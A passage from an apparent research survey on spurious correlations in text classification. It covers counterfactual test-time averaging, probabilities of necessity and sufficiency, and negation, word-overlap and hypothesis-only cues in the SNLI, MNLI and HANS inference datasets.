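The experiments measured bias as the largest gap in positive predictions between cue values among examples with the same S. With GPT-3.5, GPT-4 Turbo and Llama 3 70B, the method reduced this gap in 23 of 27 combinations of model, dataset and cue. The best of six prompts asking the model to avoid bias reduced it in 14. When GPT-3.5 predicted whether Amazon fashion reviews were helpful, the gap between positive and negative reviews fell from 0.60 to 0.19.

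A majority vote can discard information that an average keeps. In the restaurant data, the cuisine determines the predicted class, so a vote over randomly chosen cuisines is equally likely to go either way for every review. Averaging the probabilities still separates praise (0.66) from complaints (0.34).

Matton and colleagues averaged the probabilities when they tested out-of-context prompting on their models without fine-tuning. The method scored 0.552 on maths and 0.777 on occupations, both lower than CTTA with equal weights. CTTA had better edits, from a fixed template for maths and from Claude Opus for gender, while out-of-context prompting used edits from the small models being tested. Also, when a cue has two values, three random draws all give the same value a quarter of the time.

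### Asking the model to ignore the cue

Telling the model to disregard the cue takes less compute than averaging over edits, but it often fails. *Self-Blinding and Counterfactual Self-Simulation Mitigate Biases and Sycophancy in Large Language Models* (Christian and Mazor, 2026) compared a model's decisions about people with its decisions when race and gender were removed from the prompt. For GPT-4.1, the average difference was 3.85 in log-odds. Telling the model to ignore race and gender raised this to 4.64, and asking what it would have decided without knowing them raised it to 9.24. The instructions did reduce some of the average differences between groups. Giving the model the answer of a fresh copy that had seen only the redacted prompt worked much better, because the model usually adopted that answer.

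A more elaborate prompt can do better. In *SWAY*, Bhalla and Gligorić (2026) measured how much more often models chose an answer when the user leaned towards it than against it. Telling models not to be sycophantic made some of them more sycophantic. A prompt with ten worked examples, in which the model considers what it would answer if the user had suggested the opposite, brought the measure close to zero for most of the six models tested. This prompt needs only one query, though a longer one. But the measure compares overall rates, so opposite changes on different questions can cancel out.

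### Known cues, accurate edits and extra queries

CTTA works only on a cue that someone has identified and whose possible values are known. Each cue multiplies the number of versions by its number of values, so three cues with four values each require 64 predictions for every input, in addition to the editing. Likelihood weights require the probabilities of the input's words, which many commercial services do not provide.

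Edit quality matters more at prediction time than in training because each prediction depends directly on the edits of that text, while a bad edit in training is one example among many. *Counterfactual Fairness by Combining Factual and Counterfactual Predictions* gives a bound for its fixed-weight average. If every edited input is within a distance ε of the true counterfactual, and the model's prediction changes by at most L per unit of distance, then changing the cue changes the average by at most Lε. For text, ε is hard to measure, so the quality of the edits has to be checked separately.

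The model must also have learned to handle the edited versions. If the training data contained no praise of Mexican restaurants, the model's prediction for such a review would be a guess, and the average for every review containing praise would include such a guess.

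## Features the label does not depend on and features it needs

Penalties, edits and averaging all require someone to choose which cue the model should ignore. In *Competency Problems*, Gardner, Merrill and colleagues (2021) proposed treating every correlation between a single word and the label in a language understanding task as spurious, which would make this choice unnecessary. In their example, "amazing" is more common in positive film reviews, but a competent reader doesn't judge a review by that word alone, because it can also appear in negated or sarcastic sentences.

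A task is a competency problem if no single feature gives any information about the label. With two equally common labels, this means P(Y = 1 | Xᵢ) = 0.5 for every feature Xᵢ, so all the information lies in combinations of features. The restaurant data would not qualify, because the content word and the cuisine each correlate with the label. Removing both correlations would make sentiment unpredictable, because the combination of the two words adds no information about it.

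Gardner and colleagues accept that someone who only wants an accurate sentiment classifier should use the word "amazing" as a feature. Their rule is meant for testing whether a machine understands language. They also make an exception for the combination of "have" and "of", which almost determines whether a prepositional phrase modifies a verb or a noun. They do not count that correlation as an artifact.

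To explain where the correlations come from, they imagine a person who draws examples from an unbiased pool. If a word appears with a negative label, the person rejects the example with probability r and draws again. The word then has a positive label in 1/(2 − r) of the accepted examples that contain it, or 52.6% if r = 0.1. After 100 occurrences, the difference from 50% is about half a standard error, but after 10,000 it is more than five. Larger datasets therefore contain more words with a detectable correlation, although the correlations are no stronger.

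In the SNLI inference data, this test picked out many ordinary words, such as "to" for neutral pairs and "near" for entailment. Gardner and colleagues also gave single words to a model trained on SNLI. The model assigned entailment a probability 14.7 percentage points higher for the words most associated with that label than for the least associated. They warn that the model may treat these words differently in full sentences.

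### Correlation without influence, and influence without correlation

Eisenstein wrote his toy grammar in response to this rule. Each sentence names a food and describes it with a verb and an adjective. As the pizza example showed, the food can predict sentiment without affecting it. The verb and the adjective do affect sentiment, and two further parameters set how often each appears:

- β₊ is the share of positive sentences that use a plain verb and praise ("was delicious"). The rest use a negated verb and criticism ("wasn't disappointing").
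- β₋ is the share of negative sentences that use a plain verb and criticism ("was disappointing"). The rest use a negated verb and praise ("wasn't delicious").

| β₊ | β₋ | Share positive, given a negated verb | Share positive, given a praising adjective |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.9 | 0.9 | 50% | 90% |
| 0.95 | 0.8 | 20% | 83% |
| 0.9 | 0.1 | 10% | 50% |
| 0.5 | 0.5 | 50% | 50% |

In every row, changing either the verb or the adjective reverses the sentiment. But in the first row, negating the verb is uncorrelated with the sentiment, so neither correlation nor influence implies the other.

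Only the last row satisfies Gardner and colleagues' rule for both words, and the rule also requires the foods to be balanced. Eisenstein points out that a larger grammar would add more such conditions, so realistic datasets will almost never meet them all. Violations can also occur without biased annotators. The second row, for example, could arise because people say "wasn't great" more often than "wasn't bad".

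Researchers worry about models that treat "not" as a sign of one label, but rarely about models that treat "delicious" as a sign of praise. Neither criterion explains the difference. In the grammar, sentiment depends symmetrically on whether the verb is negated and whether the adjective is praise, so the label is not invariant to either. Balancing the data can also make either one uninformative, with β₊ = β₋ for the verb or β₊ = 1 − β₋ for the adjective. Eisenstein concludes that singling out negation needs a further reason. He suggests looking across many tasks and preferring features that each inform only a few labels directly, but does not develop the idea.

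### Necessity and sufficiency

In *Are All Spurious Features in Natural Language Alike?*, Joshi, Pan and He use two probabilities that the computer scientist Judea Pearl defined in 1999. For a feature Xᵢ = xᵢ, a label y and the rest of the text x₋ᵢ, the probability of necessity (PN) is

PN = P( Y(Xᵢ ≠ xᵢ) ≠ y | Xᵢ = xᵢ, X₋ᵢ = x₋ᵢ, Y = y ).

This starts from a text that has both the feature and the label, and gives the chance that the label would change if another word that fits the context replaced the feature. The probability of sufficiency (PS) is

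PS = P( Y(Xᵢ = xᵢ) = y | Xᵢ ≠ xᵢ, X₋ᵢ = x₋ᵢ, Y ≠ y ).

The probability of sufficiency (PS) is the chance that adding a feature to a text that has neither the feature nor the label would produce the label. Adding "the movie is brilliant" to a review that isn't positive will often make it positive, so that sentence has a high PS.

As in the test for sensitivity, the label has to be a reader's judgement of the text. If it were the reviewer's private opinion, the probability of necessity (PN) and the probability of sufficiency (PS) would be zero for every word, because changing a word in the review would not change that opinion.

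Whether a feature is necessary or sufficient for a label also depends on the context. "Not" is necessary for the contradiction between "The differential compounds to a hefty sum over time" and "The differential will not grow". But when the premise is "The woman was happy" and the hypothesis is that the woman angrily remarked "This will not work!", her anger already contradicts the premise, so "not" is unnecessary. Even a film title can affect the label, as in "This movie was on a similar level as Titanic". Joshi, Pan and He therefore average the probability of necessity (PN) and the probability of sufficiency (PS) over the contexts in which a feature appears or could appear.

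### When invariance is the right demand

Irrelevant features have a low probability of necessity (PN) and a low probability of sufficiency (PS) for the label. In "Spielberg's new film is brilliant", replacing the director's name leaves the sentiment unchanged, and adding the name to another review would not make it positive. A model whose prediction changes with the name is making a mistake, so counterfactual invariance is the right requirement for these features.

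Other features are necessary but not sufficient, with high PN and low PS. Joshi, Pan and He put many of the features that researchers call spurious in this group, including "not" and, in language inference, word overlap between the premise and hypothesis. A model should use these features, and goes wrong only if it ignores the other words that help determine the label. It may ignore them because "not" is correlated with one label in the training data, or because it has not learned how "not" combines with other words, as in a double negation.

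In Eisenstein's grammar, invariance to negation makes a predictor both less accurate and less robust. In the first row of the table, the invariant predictor, which uses only the adjective, is right 90% of the time, while one that uses both the verb and the adjective is always right. If negated verbs become as common as plain ones, as in the last row, the invariant predictor's accuracy drops to 50%, while the other predictor is still always right. The right test for a feature like negation is counterfactual sensitivity, which means keeping "not" in place, changing the words around it so that the label changes, and checking whether the prediction changes to match.

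To check their grouping, Joshi, Pan and He had a language model replace each feature in a random sample of 20 examples, then labelled the results themselves. They estimated a PN of 0.8 for negation, 0.7 for word overlap and 0 for added punctuation. The sample is too small for precise figures, but it clearly separates punctuation from the other two. They did not estimate PS this way, so the claim that negation and overlap have low PS rests on reasoning and examples.

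The PN of overlap also depends on what replaces the overlapping words. Editing "The actor paid the doctor" to "The teacher paid the doctor" changes the label, but editing it to "An actor paid the doctor" doesn't. *UNMASK* has a language model remove overlap from sentence pairs while preserving the relation between the two sentences. Such edits keep the label the same by design, so the PN of overlap is zero. A high PN under random replacement may therefore reflect only the meaning of the replaced words, not the amount of overlap.

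### Spuriousness as 1 minus PS

Joshi, Pan and He define the spuriousness of a feature for a label as 1 − PS, where PS is the probability of sufficiency, and call the feature spurious if its spuriousness is above zero. They intend a feature to count as non-spurious only if it is sufficient in every context, but admit that this may be too strict, because context can change the effect of almost any word. By this standard "amazing" would be spurious, much as Gardner and colleagues claimed. In practice, they suggest treating features with high PS as non-spurious, but give no threshold.

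The definition also doesn't separate a director's name from "not", since both are supposed to have a low probability of sufficiency (PS). Only the probability of necessity (PN) determines which of them a model should ignore.

The formula is too lenient in some cases. Adding negation to any positive sentence in Eisenstein's grammar makes it negative, so the PS of negation for the negative label is 1 and its spuriousness is 0. Yet in the first row of the table, only half of the sentences with a negated verb are negative. PS doesn't reflect this because it covers only texts that don't already have the label, which excludes the negative sentences that negation would make positive. The share of all texts that would have the label if the feature were present, P(Y(Xᵢ = xᵢ) = y), is closer to what "sufficient in every context" means. This share is 50% for negation in the first row.

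### Balancing and erasure experiments

In 2022, Joshi, Pan and He tested whether two common remedies work differently on irrelevant and necessary features. They trained RoBERTa-large on the MNLI inference data. Their irrelevant feature was a pair of exclamation marks. They added it to the end of 25% of the hypotheses, and 90% of those examples had the label neutral. Their necessary feature was word overlap.

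The first remedy was balancing, which makes each label equally common with and without the feature. The balanced data was then divided into two groups by feature, and a model trained on one group was tested on the other. When the feature was exclamation marks, models performed similarly on both groups. When the feature was word overlap, models trained on pairs whose premise contained more than 80% of the hypothesis's words did poorly on pairs whose premise contained less than 20%, especially when the right answer was entailment.

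Their explanation is that the overlap groups require different knowledge. Recognising that "the whole week" means "the entire week" takes knowledge of synonyms, while inferring that someone who lives in northern Canada lives in a cold place takes knowledge of the world. That is plausible, but the two features differ in more than whether the label depends on them. The researchers planted the exclamation marks, so the marked and unmarked pairs were otherwise alike, whereas overlap occurs naturally and comes with many other differences. An irrelevant feature that occurs naturally, such as a director's name, might also divide the data into groups of unequal difficulty.

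The second remedy, erasure, trains a simple classifier to predict the feature from the model's internal representation, removes the direction the classifier used, and repeats. After about 300 rounds, overlap was much harder to predict, and accuracy on the hardest group of inference pairs had fallen sharply. Erasing the exclamation marks did not significantly reduce accuracy. Erasing negation had an effect between these two, with accuracy holding up for longer than it did for overlap and then dropping suddenly.

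They also measured how easily a simple classifier could read each feature after different kinds of training. A higher score means the feature is easier to read.

| Training method | Word overlap | Negation | Exclamation marks |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary | 3.5 | 2.6 | 47.6 |
| Balanced by subsampling | 3.6 | 2.6 | 10.2 |
| Group-DRO (minimises the worst group's loss) | 4.7 | 2.8 | 14.7 |
| Product of experts | 4.2 | 2.8 | 42.9 |
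| Debiased focal loss | 3.9 | 2.9 | 48.5 |

No method made overlap or negation harder to detect in the representation, as we would expect if the model needs them. Two methods made the exclamation marks much harder to detect, but the last two had little effect. Even after balancing, the classifier detected the marks with 97.7% accuracy. A feature's presence in the representation is therefore poor evidence that the model uses it.

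A synthetic task avoids the problem of comparing planted features with natural ones. The inputs were sequences of ten symbols, and the feature was the presence of a 2. In one version, the label depended only on whether the first two symbols matched. In the other, the presence of a 2 reversed that label. As the researchers weakened the correlation between the 2 and the label, the 2 became harder to read from the model in the first version but stayed easy to read in the second. This result is better evidence that necessity, rather than naturalness, keeps a feature in the representation. However, by the formula, the 2 in the second version has both a PN and a PS of 1, so it is not an example of a feature with low PS.

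Balancing can still help with necessary features, because it gives more weight to rare combinations such as entailment with negation. In 2026, *UNMASK* retrained the last layer of BERT and RoBERTa on balanced groups. This raised accuracy by up to 12.58 percentage points on HANS, a test built from pairs with complete word overlap.

### Estimating PN and PS from existing text

Editing and labelling texts is slow, so later methods estimate PN and PS from data that already exist. Tian and Pearl (2013), in *Probabilities of Causation*, a paper that first appeared in 2000, explain why this is difficult. As with invariance, frequencies alone do not determine either quantity, even without confounding. Let x mean that the feature is present and y that the label occurs, with x′ and y′ for their absence. Without confounding, the data give a range:

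max[0, P(y | x) − P(y | x′)] / P(y | x) ≤ PN ≤ min[P(y | x), P(y′ | x′)] / P(y | x).

PN equals the lower limit of its range if monotonicity holds. Negation violates monotonicity because it can remove a label as well as produce it. In the first row of the grammar table, half of the sentences are negative whether or not the verb is negated, so PN could be anywhere from 0 to 1. Assuming monotonicity gives a PN of 0, but the true value is 1.

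More recent theory has narrowed the ranges but has not removed the problem. *Bounding Probabilities of Causation with Partial Causal Diagrams* (2026) uses incomplete knowledge of the causal graph to rule out some possibilities. Methods that require a single number usually make the strong assumptions instead. For example, *Invariant Learning via Probability of Sufficient and Necessary Causes* (2023) assumes monotonicity and no confounding to find features that are both necessary and sufficient.

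In *Mitigating Spurious Correlations via Counterfactual Contrastive Learning* (2025), Cheng, Zhou and colleagues apply the idea to individual words. They found that a word's average effect on sentiment shrinks when other words express the same opinion. In book reviews, the effect of a positive word fell from 0.547 to 0.239 as the surplus of other positive words rose from zero to three. They therefore rank words by a weighted sum of the probability of necessity (PN) and the probability of sufficiency (PS), and train a classifier to rely on the top-ranked words.

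Their formula for PN has the same problem, because it divides the word's effect by the probability of the label when the word is present. Suppose "excellent and marvelous" is positive with probability 0.99, and with probability 0.95 without "excellent". The effect of "excellent" is 0.04, and its PN is 0.04/0.99, or about 0.04. PS does better, at 0.04/0.05 = 0.8.

Confounding is a more serious problem. Cheng and colleagues assume that, given the rest of the sentence, nothing else links a word's presence to the sentiment. In the restaurant data, the city or the selection rule links them, and neither appears in the text. Even with perfectly estimated probabilities, their formulas give cuisine a PN and PS of 0.71, when the true values are zero, and give the content word only 0.35.

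Here the ranking is wrong, and Cheng and colleagues say they need a ranking that puts the right words on top, even if the estimates are inaccurate. They also acknowledge that "not", "never" and "hardly" violate monotonicity. These are the words for which the difference between necessary and irrelevant features matters most, and adding PN and PS also hides that difference.

The method did improve sentiment classification. It was the most accurate of six methods in 14 of 18 tests on a different kind of review from the training data, and it beat ordinary training by 0.1 to 4.9 percentage points. The scores can evidently help select words without being credible estimates of PN and PS.

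Zhou and Zhu (2024), in *Fighting Spurious Correlations in Text Classification via a Causal Learning Perspective*, compute a combined score for each number in BERT's final representation of a text. They remove one number at a time and compare the model's predictions. This measures what the model relies on, not what the true label depends on. When a text praises an Indian restaurant, removing the cuisine's contribution lowers the best prediction from the training data from 0.994 to 0.90, while removing the content word's contribution lowers it only to 0.95, so a method that rewards such effects would favour the cuisine.

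Another problem with the printed formula is that it subtracts the probability that the label is absent after the feature is removed, whereas Tian and Pearl subtract the probability that the label is present. A feature whose removal changes nothing can then get the highest possible score. The difference may be a misprint.

Zhou and Zhu also give more weight to examples that an initial model got wrong, much as RAD does. Their full method raised accuracy on MultiNLI's worst group from 67.9% to 75.2%. On restyled Yelp reviews, adding the causal score improved worst-group accuracy by 0.4 points without the reweighting and by 1.7 points with it. Each figure comes from a single training run, so the score's contribution is uncertain.

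Researchers can test what a model's output depends on without these assumptions by changing the input and running the model again. Pawar, Ramanayake and colleagues (2026) did this in *Necessary or Sufficient?* with eight Claude, GPT and Gemini models. The models recommended financial advisers or rated the risk of prompts, and named three factors as the most important. The necessity score is how often changing a factor changes the output. The sufficiency score is how often the output stays the same when the researchers keep the factor and remove the other changeable information, which differs from adding an absent feature. In 57.6% of the adviser recommendations, a factor the model had not named had a higher necessity score than at least one it had named.

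These scores also depend on what replaces the feature. In the risk ratings, the factor that models named first had an average necessity score of 0.71 when Pawar and colleagues replaced it with a contrasting value, but 0.31 when they replaced it with a different expression of the same risk.

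## Negation, word overlap and hypothesis-only cues in language inference

Many of the best-known examples of spurious cues in text come from natural language inference, where a model predicts whether a premise entails, contradicts or is neutral to a hypothesis. Most of the evidence concerns two datasets, SNLI and MNLI, where the cues came from the way people wrote the examples.

### How SNLI and MNLI were made

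For SNLI, crowdworkers read a photograph's caption as the premise and wrote three hypotheses: one definitely true given the premise, one possibly true and one definitely not true (Gururangan, Swayamdipta and colleagues, 2018, *Annotation Artifacts in Natural Language Inference Data*). One premise describes a woman selling bamboo sticks and talking to two men on a loading dock. The entailed hypothesis is that there are at least three people on the dock. The neutral hypothesis adds a motive: "A woman is selling bamboo sticks to help provide for her family." The contradiction adds a negation: "A woman is not taking money for any of her sticks."

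SNLI has about 570,000 pairs. MNLI was built with a similar procedure, but its premises come from a range of written and spoken sources (*Lost in Inference*, 2024).

In both datasets, the label came first and the worker wrote a hypothesis to fit it, so the task is anticausal. However, other annotators later judged 56,951 of the finished SNLI pairs. *A large annotated corpus for learning natural language inference* (2015) reports that their consensus differed from the writer's label in 6.8% of them. For those pairs, the final label depends on how people read the text. But the check covered only about a tenth of the dataset, so nearly all the labels are the ones the workers started from.

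People who write hypotheses to order tend to fall into routines. The SNLI instructions gave them an example with the premise "Two dogs are running through a field". The entailed hypothesis mentioned "animals outdoors", the neutral one added the purpose "to catch a stick", and the contradiction put the pets on a couch. Gururangan and colleagues found the same strategies throughout the dataset and suggest that the example prompted some of them.

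### Negation

Negating the premise is an easy way to contradict it. *Hypothesis Only Baselines in Natural Language Inference* (Poliak, Naradowsky and colleagues, 2018) reports that all 52 uses of "Nobody" in SNLI hypotheses were in contradictions, as were 84% of the uses of "no". The association is weaker in MNLI but still strong. The statistics in *UNMASK* imply that 53% of MNLI hypotheses with a negation word are contradictions, compared with about 28% of those without one. Only 1,521 of the 206,175 pairs in one standard MNLI training set are entailments with "nobody", "no", "never" or "nothing", according to *Selective Classification Can Magnify Disparities Across Groups* (2020).

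Whether a model should be invariant to this cue depends on what Z represents. If Z is the negation word itself, the model should not be invariant to it, because removing the word can change the correct label. Without its negation, the contradictory hypothesis above becomes "A woman is taking money for her sticks", which fits the premise.

Z can also represent a worker's habit of using negation to contradict a premise. The counterfactual text is what the same worker would have written without negation for the same premise and label, perhaps "A woman is giving her sticks away". Both hypotheses contradict the premise, so the prediction should be the same. A model can meet this requirement and still use the word "not", because the requirement allows different predictions for a sentence and its negation.

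Some evidence suggests that writers' habits contribute to the association between negation words and contradiction. In the Indonesian dataset from *IndoNLI* (2021), the three words most associated with contradiction were all negation words when lay people wrote the hypotheses, but only one of the three was when experts wrote them. An association that came only from the meaning of contradiction should not depend so much on who wrote the hypotheses. Expertise does not always remove the habit, though. In *MedNLI Is Not Immune*, Herlihy and Rudinger (2021) found that contradictions in a dataset annotated by physicians also relied on explicit negation, or on stating that the patient was healthy.

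Eisenstein argued that neither correlation nor counterfactual invariance gives a reason to worry more about negation than about adjectives of praise. In these datasets, the writers' habits are a reason to worry more about negation, because a model that has learned those habits may do badly on text by other writers.

### The MNLI experiment of Veitch and colleagues

Veitch and colleagues tested their penalties on MNLI, treating the writer's intention to use negation as the cue. Nobody recorded that intention, so as a proxy they checked whether the hypothesis contained a word from a short list of negation words. They classed the task as anticausal, so the conditional penalty is appropriate. The marginal penalty would push the model to predict "contradiction" equally often for hypotheses with and without a negation word, although the true rates are 53% with one and 28% without.

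Veitch and colleagues divided the test pairs into six groups by label and negation, and measured BERT's accuracy on its worst group. The conditional penalty raised this accuracy considerably and only slightly reduced overall accuracy. The marginal penalty was no better than ordinary training. They plotted these results without giving exact figures, but in the later *UNMASK* experiments, an ordinary BERT model was about 85% accurate on MNLI overall and 62% on its worst group, neutral pairs with negation.

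Veitch and colleagues did not compare predictions for edited MNLI pairs, so the experiment does not establish counterfactual invariance. The proxy is also imperfect, because a worker given the premise "No one came" might write "Nobody came" as an entailment. The negation would then come from the premise rather than from a habit of using negation to contradict it.

The premise also poses a problem for the causal graph. It existed before the worker saw a label, so the cue does not influence it, and it belongs to the cue-free part of the text. But the premise may affect how convenient it is to use negation, and the graph excludes this kind of link from the premise to the cue.

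### Word overlap and HANS

Workers could also produce an entailment by deleting words from the premise. In SNLI, 8.8% of entailed hypotheses use only words from their premise, compared with 0.2% of other hypotheses. A model could therefore learn that a premise entails any hypothesis that uses only its words.

McCoy, Pavlick and Linzen (2019), in *Right for the Wrong Reasons*, tested the rule that a premise entails any hypothesis made up of its words. They found 2,158 training pairs in MNLI that support the rule and 261 that contradict it. These exceptions may not prevent a model from learning the rule, because in 133 of them the premise contains a negation that the hypothesis lacks, as in "I don't care" and "I care". The model could handle those pairs with a separate rule about negation.

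The HANS test set contains 30,000 premise-hypothesis pairs generated from 30 templates. Every hypothesis uses only words from its premise, but only half follow from it. The set tests three versions of the rule that word overlap implies entailment. The table gives BERT's accuracy after training on MNLI.

| Rule: the premise entails | A pair that breaks the rule | Accuracy: entailment | Accuracy: no entailment |
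|---|---|---|---|
| Any hypothesis made from its words | "The doctor was paid by the actor" / "The doctor paid the actor" | 95% | 16% |
| Any unbroken sequence of its words | "The doctor near the actor danced" / "The actor danced" | 99% | 4% |
| Any complete phrase or clause in it | "If the artist slept, the actor ran" / "The artist slept" | 98% | 16% |

The same model was 84% accurate on MNLI. Crowdworkers found HANS harder than MNLI and were 76% accurate on it, but they did about equally well on both kinds of HANS pair. Their mistakes therefore don't suggest that they were following the rule.

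The training data seem to be largely responsible. When McCoy and colleagues added 30,000 new pairs from the HANS templates to the training data, BERT got almost every HANS pair right and did no worse on MNLI. But what it learned did not always carry over to new sentence types. When they left passive sentences with entailed hypotheses out of the added data, BERT got all of those wrong, probably because the remaining passives were all non-entailments.

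### What changing the overlap means

*Are All Spurious Features in Natural Language Alike?* uses the premise "The doctor was paid by the actor" to argue that word overlap matters to the label. The second and last rows of the table add two hypotheses.

| Hypothesis | Words also in the premise | Label |
|---|---|---|
| The actor paid the doctor | 5 of 5 | Entailment |
| The doctor paid the actor | 5 of 5 | Not entailment |
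| The teacher paid the doctor | 4 of 5 | Neutral |
| The actor paid the guard | 4 of 5 | Neutral |
| An actor paid the doctor | 4 of 5 | Entailment |
| The physician received money from the actor | 3 of 7 | Entailment |

Swapping the doctor and the actor changes the label but not the word overlap, because the label depends on who paid whom, while the overlap depends only on which words the two sentences share.

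Whether a model should be invariant to word overlap therefore depends on the edit. The prediction should usually change if the new words merely fit the sentence, but it should stay the same if a rewording preserves the hypothesis's relation to the premise. Even a model that is invariant to such rewordings has to compare the words in the two sentences to tell that both mention the same doctor.

### Why two tests of overlap disagree

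Joshi, Pan and He trained RoBERTa-large on MNLI and tested it on two sets of pairs with high word overlap. It correctly classified 56.2% of the non-entailment pairs in HANS, but 93.6% of the non-entailment pairs in MNLI's held-out data that had more than 80% of the hypothesis's words in the premise. BERT scored 12.9% and 82.5%.

If the models had relied on overlap alone, they would have failed on both sets. Joshi, Pan and He attribute the gap to other differences between the sets. HANS requires knowledge of constructions that are rare in MNLI, such as the passive voice and adverbs like "probably". Results within HANS support this explanation. In the *UNMASK* experiments, the smaller RoBERTa-base got 81% of the non-entailment pairs right when the hypothesis rearranged the premise's words, but only 30% when it repeated an unbroken sequence of them, even though the overlap was complete in both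 cases.

The 93.6% figure may also be too favourable. In many of the high-overlap MNLI pairs that are not entailments, the hypothesis probably differs from the premise by a negation, as it did in about half of the exceptions McCoy and colleagues counted. A model could get these pairs right by using the negation cue, without understanding the sentences.

HANS still provides evidence of reliance on overlap. RoBERTa-large was right about 99.9% of the entailed pairs, so nearly all its mistakes were non-entailed pairs that it labelled as entailed, as the overlap rule predicts. But its error rate depends on the grammar as well as the overlap.

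### Models that see only the hypothesis

Gururangan and colleagues trained a simple text classifier on the hypotheses alone. It correctly labeled 67.0% of SNLI pairs and 53.9% of MNLI pairs, compared with 34% and 35% for always choosing the most common label. Poliak and colleagues did the same with a neural network on ten datasets, and it beat the most common label on six of them. The table shows four of the ten.

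| Dataset | Source of the hypotheses | Hypothesis only | Most common label |
|---|---|---|---|
| SNLI | Workers wrote them | 69.0% | 34.3% |
| MNLI | Workers wrote them | 55.5% | 35.5% |
| SICK | Rules generated them, and people judged the pairs | 56.9% | 56.9% |
| SPR | Templates generated them from existing annotations | 86.6% | 65.4% |

A hypothesis-only model never receives the premise, so its predictions are invariant to changes in the premise. It therefore lacks counterfactual sensitivity. For example, "The judge was paid by the actor" entails "The actor paid the judge", but "The actor was paid by the judge" does not. The model must give both pairs the same label because they share a hypothesis.

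The success of a hypothesis-only classifier shows that the dataset's hypotheses contain clues to the label, but not that a model given both sentences ignores the premise. Gururangan and colleagues tested three full models separately on the pairs that their hypothesis-only classifier got right and on those it got wrong. On SNLI, the best of the three scored 93.4% on the first set and 72.7% on the second. It evidently benefited from the clues, but it could not have reached 72.7% on the harder pairs with those clues alone.

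Changing the premise is a more direct test, and BERT models trained on ordinary pairs did badly on it in experiments by Kaushik and colleagues.

### Whether revealing words are spurious

Many words that reveal the label also help determine it. Removing "to help provide for her family" from the neutral hypothesis above leaves "A woman is selling bamboo sticks", which the premise entails. Poliak and colleagues found that 88% of the hypotheses containing "sleeping" were contradictions, because the photographs usually show people doing something. Replacing "sleeping" with the activity in the caption would remove the contradiction. A model should therefore use these words, but only by comparing them with the premise.

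As with negation, the writer's choice among possible hypotheses is a better candidate for invariance. The writer could have contradicted a caption about running with "sleeping" or "sitting on a couch", and the prediction should be the same for both.

Hypothesis length is closer to a purely irrelevant cue, because making a statement wordier without changing its meaning doesn't change its relation to the premise. Yet length is correlated with the label in SNLI, where half of the hypotheses with at least 12 words are neutral and about half of those with five or fewer are entailments.

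World knowledge can be a legitimate basis for predicting a hypothesis's label without the premise. In the SPR dataset, a model can use it to predict that "Experts were sentient" is true and "The campaign was sentient" is false. Poliak and colleagues distinguish this from statistical accidents of the dataset, although they consider pairs that require the premise a more interesting test of inference.

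Deleting sentence pairs with obvious clues can create new clues. Gururangan and colleagues point out that removing the contradictions containing "no" from a dataset will leave the word mostly in neutral and entailed hypotheses. They suggest balancing the clues across labels instead.

### Finding the cues automatically

Researchers found these cues by inspecting the data. Ravuru and Srivastava automated the search in August 2026 with *UNMASK*, in four stages:

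1. GPT-4o reads small batches of MNLI pairs without labels and proposes surface patterns, each written as a line of code that tests whether a pair has the pattern.
2. Statistical tests on 5,000 pairs keep patterns that are reliably associated with a label. From 625 proposals, this left a final list of ten.
3. GPT-4o rewrites pairs to remove a pattern while preserving the relation between the sentences, and a second model, Qwen3-32B, checks the label. If the classifier's probability for the associated label falls significantly, and by more than three percentage points, the pattern counts as a verified cue.
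4. The verified patterns define groups of examples for retraining.

The search rediscovered overlap, negation and length. Nine of the ten patterns passed verification for BERT, and six passed for RoBERTa. The table shows four of the patterns and the average drop in probability when they are removed.

| Pattern | Associated label | Fall in probability |
|---|---|---|
| The sentences share more than two words | Entailment | 15.0 points |
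| More than half the words overlap | Entailment | 13.2 points |
| The hypothesis is over 1.5 times as long as the premise | Neutral | 11.1 points |
| The hypothesis contains a negation word | Contradiction | 7.9 points |

The pattern that failed the test for both models combined a word like "always" in the premise with one like "never" in the hypothesis. Ravuru and Srivastava cite this failure as evidence that a strong association in the data doesn't mean a model uses it. But removing the pattern lowered the probability by 7.4 points, almost as much as removing negation did, and only 27 edited pairs were available. They estimate that the test had about a one in three chance of detecting an effect of the observed size, so the failure is only weak evidence that the models don't use the pattern.

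The best retraining method raised BERT's accuracy on HANS from 52.4% to 65.0%. It gave more weight to rare combinations of pattern and label, and trained BERT together with a small model whose only input is which patterns are present, so that BERT gains less from learning what the patterns already predict. Retraining only BERT's last layer on balanced groups did not help on HANS, although it was the best method for detecting toxic comments.

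Even after the best retraining, BERT correctly classified only 19% of the non-entailment pairs whose hypothesis repeats an unbroken sequence of the premise's words. RoBERTa scored 74.5% on HANS overall before retraining and gained 4.1 points.

### Whether the edits preserve meaning

A fall in probability is evidence of a shortcut only if the correct label stayed the same. One human reviewer checked 50 of the accepted inference edits and found that 45 clearly preserved the label. The other five were borderline, such as a change from "never" to "rarely". The errors tended to turn entailments and contradictions into neutral pairs.

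Such errors lower the probability of the original label even for a model that reads both sentences correctly. If a tenth of the edits changed the label, and the model's probability fell by 80 percentage points on each, the average would fall by eight points, about as much as it did for negation. This assumption is pessimistic because the five cases were borderline. The falls of 11 to 15 points for overlap and length are harder to explain this way.

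The edits also remove the listed negation words more reliably than they remove negation itself. In one example, the edit replaced "neither" and "no one" in the hypothesis with "cannot" and "unknown". The new version is still negative in meaning, but "cannot" was not on the list. The experiment therefore tests whether BERT's predictions depend on certain words when the meaning stays the same, not whether BERT should ignore negation.

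Removing the pattern "share more than two words" can require drastic rewriting, because the two sentences can then have at most two words in common, including words like "the". Recognising an entailment then requires more knowledge of synonyms, so even a careful reader might be less confident. Edits also often removed several patterns at once, and Ravuru and Srivastava acknowledge that each measured effect is an upper limit on what one pattern contributes.

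A control that paraphrased the text but kept the pattern would help separate the pattern's effect from the effect of rewording. The sentiment experiments are a partial substitute, since removing 13 patterns such as "contains 'excellent' or 'fantastic'" while preserving the sentiment changed the average probability by less than one point. Rewriting text with GPT-4o evidently does not always make a classifier less confident, although rewording may disturb inference more than it disturbs sentiment classification.

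### Current language models

BERT and RoBERTa are small, old models, so their failures are weak evidence of how current models behave. While choosing a model to check their edits, Ravuru and Srivastava compared several newer models with human judgements on 1,350 inference pairs. Versions of Gemini and Claude, along with Qwen3-32B, matched the majority human judgement on about 80% to 82% of the pairs. The pairs came from a benchmark of cases on which people often disagree, so some of the mismatches may reflect real ambiguity. The comparison did not separate pairs with misleading negation or overlap from the rest, so it does not show whether the models rely on these cues.

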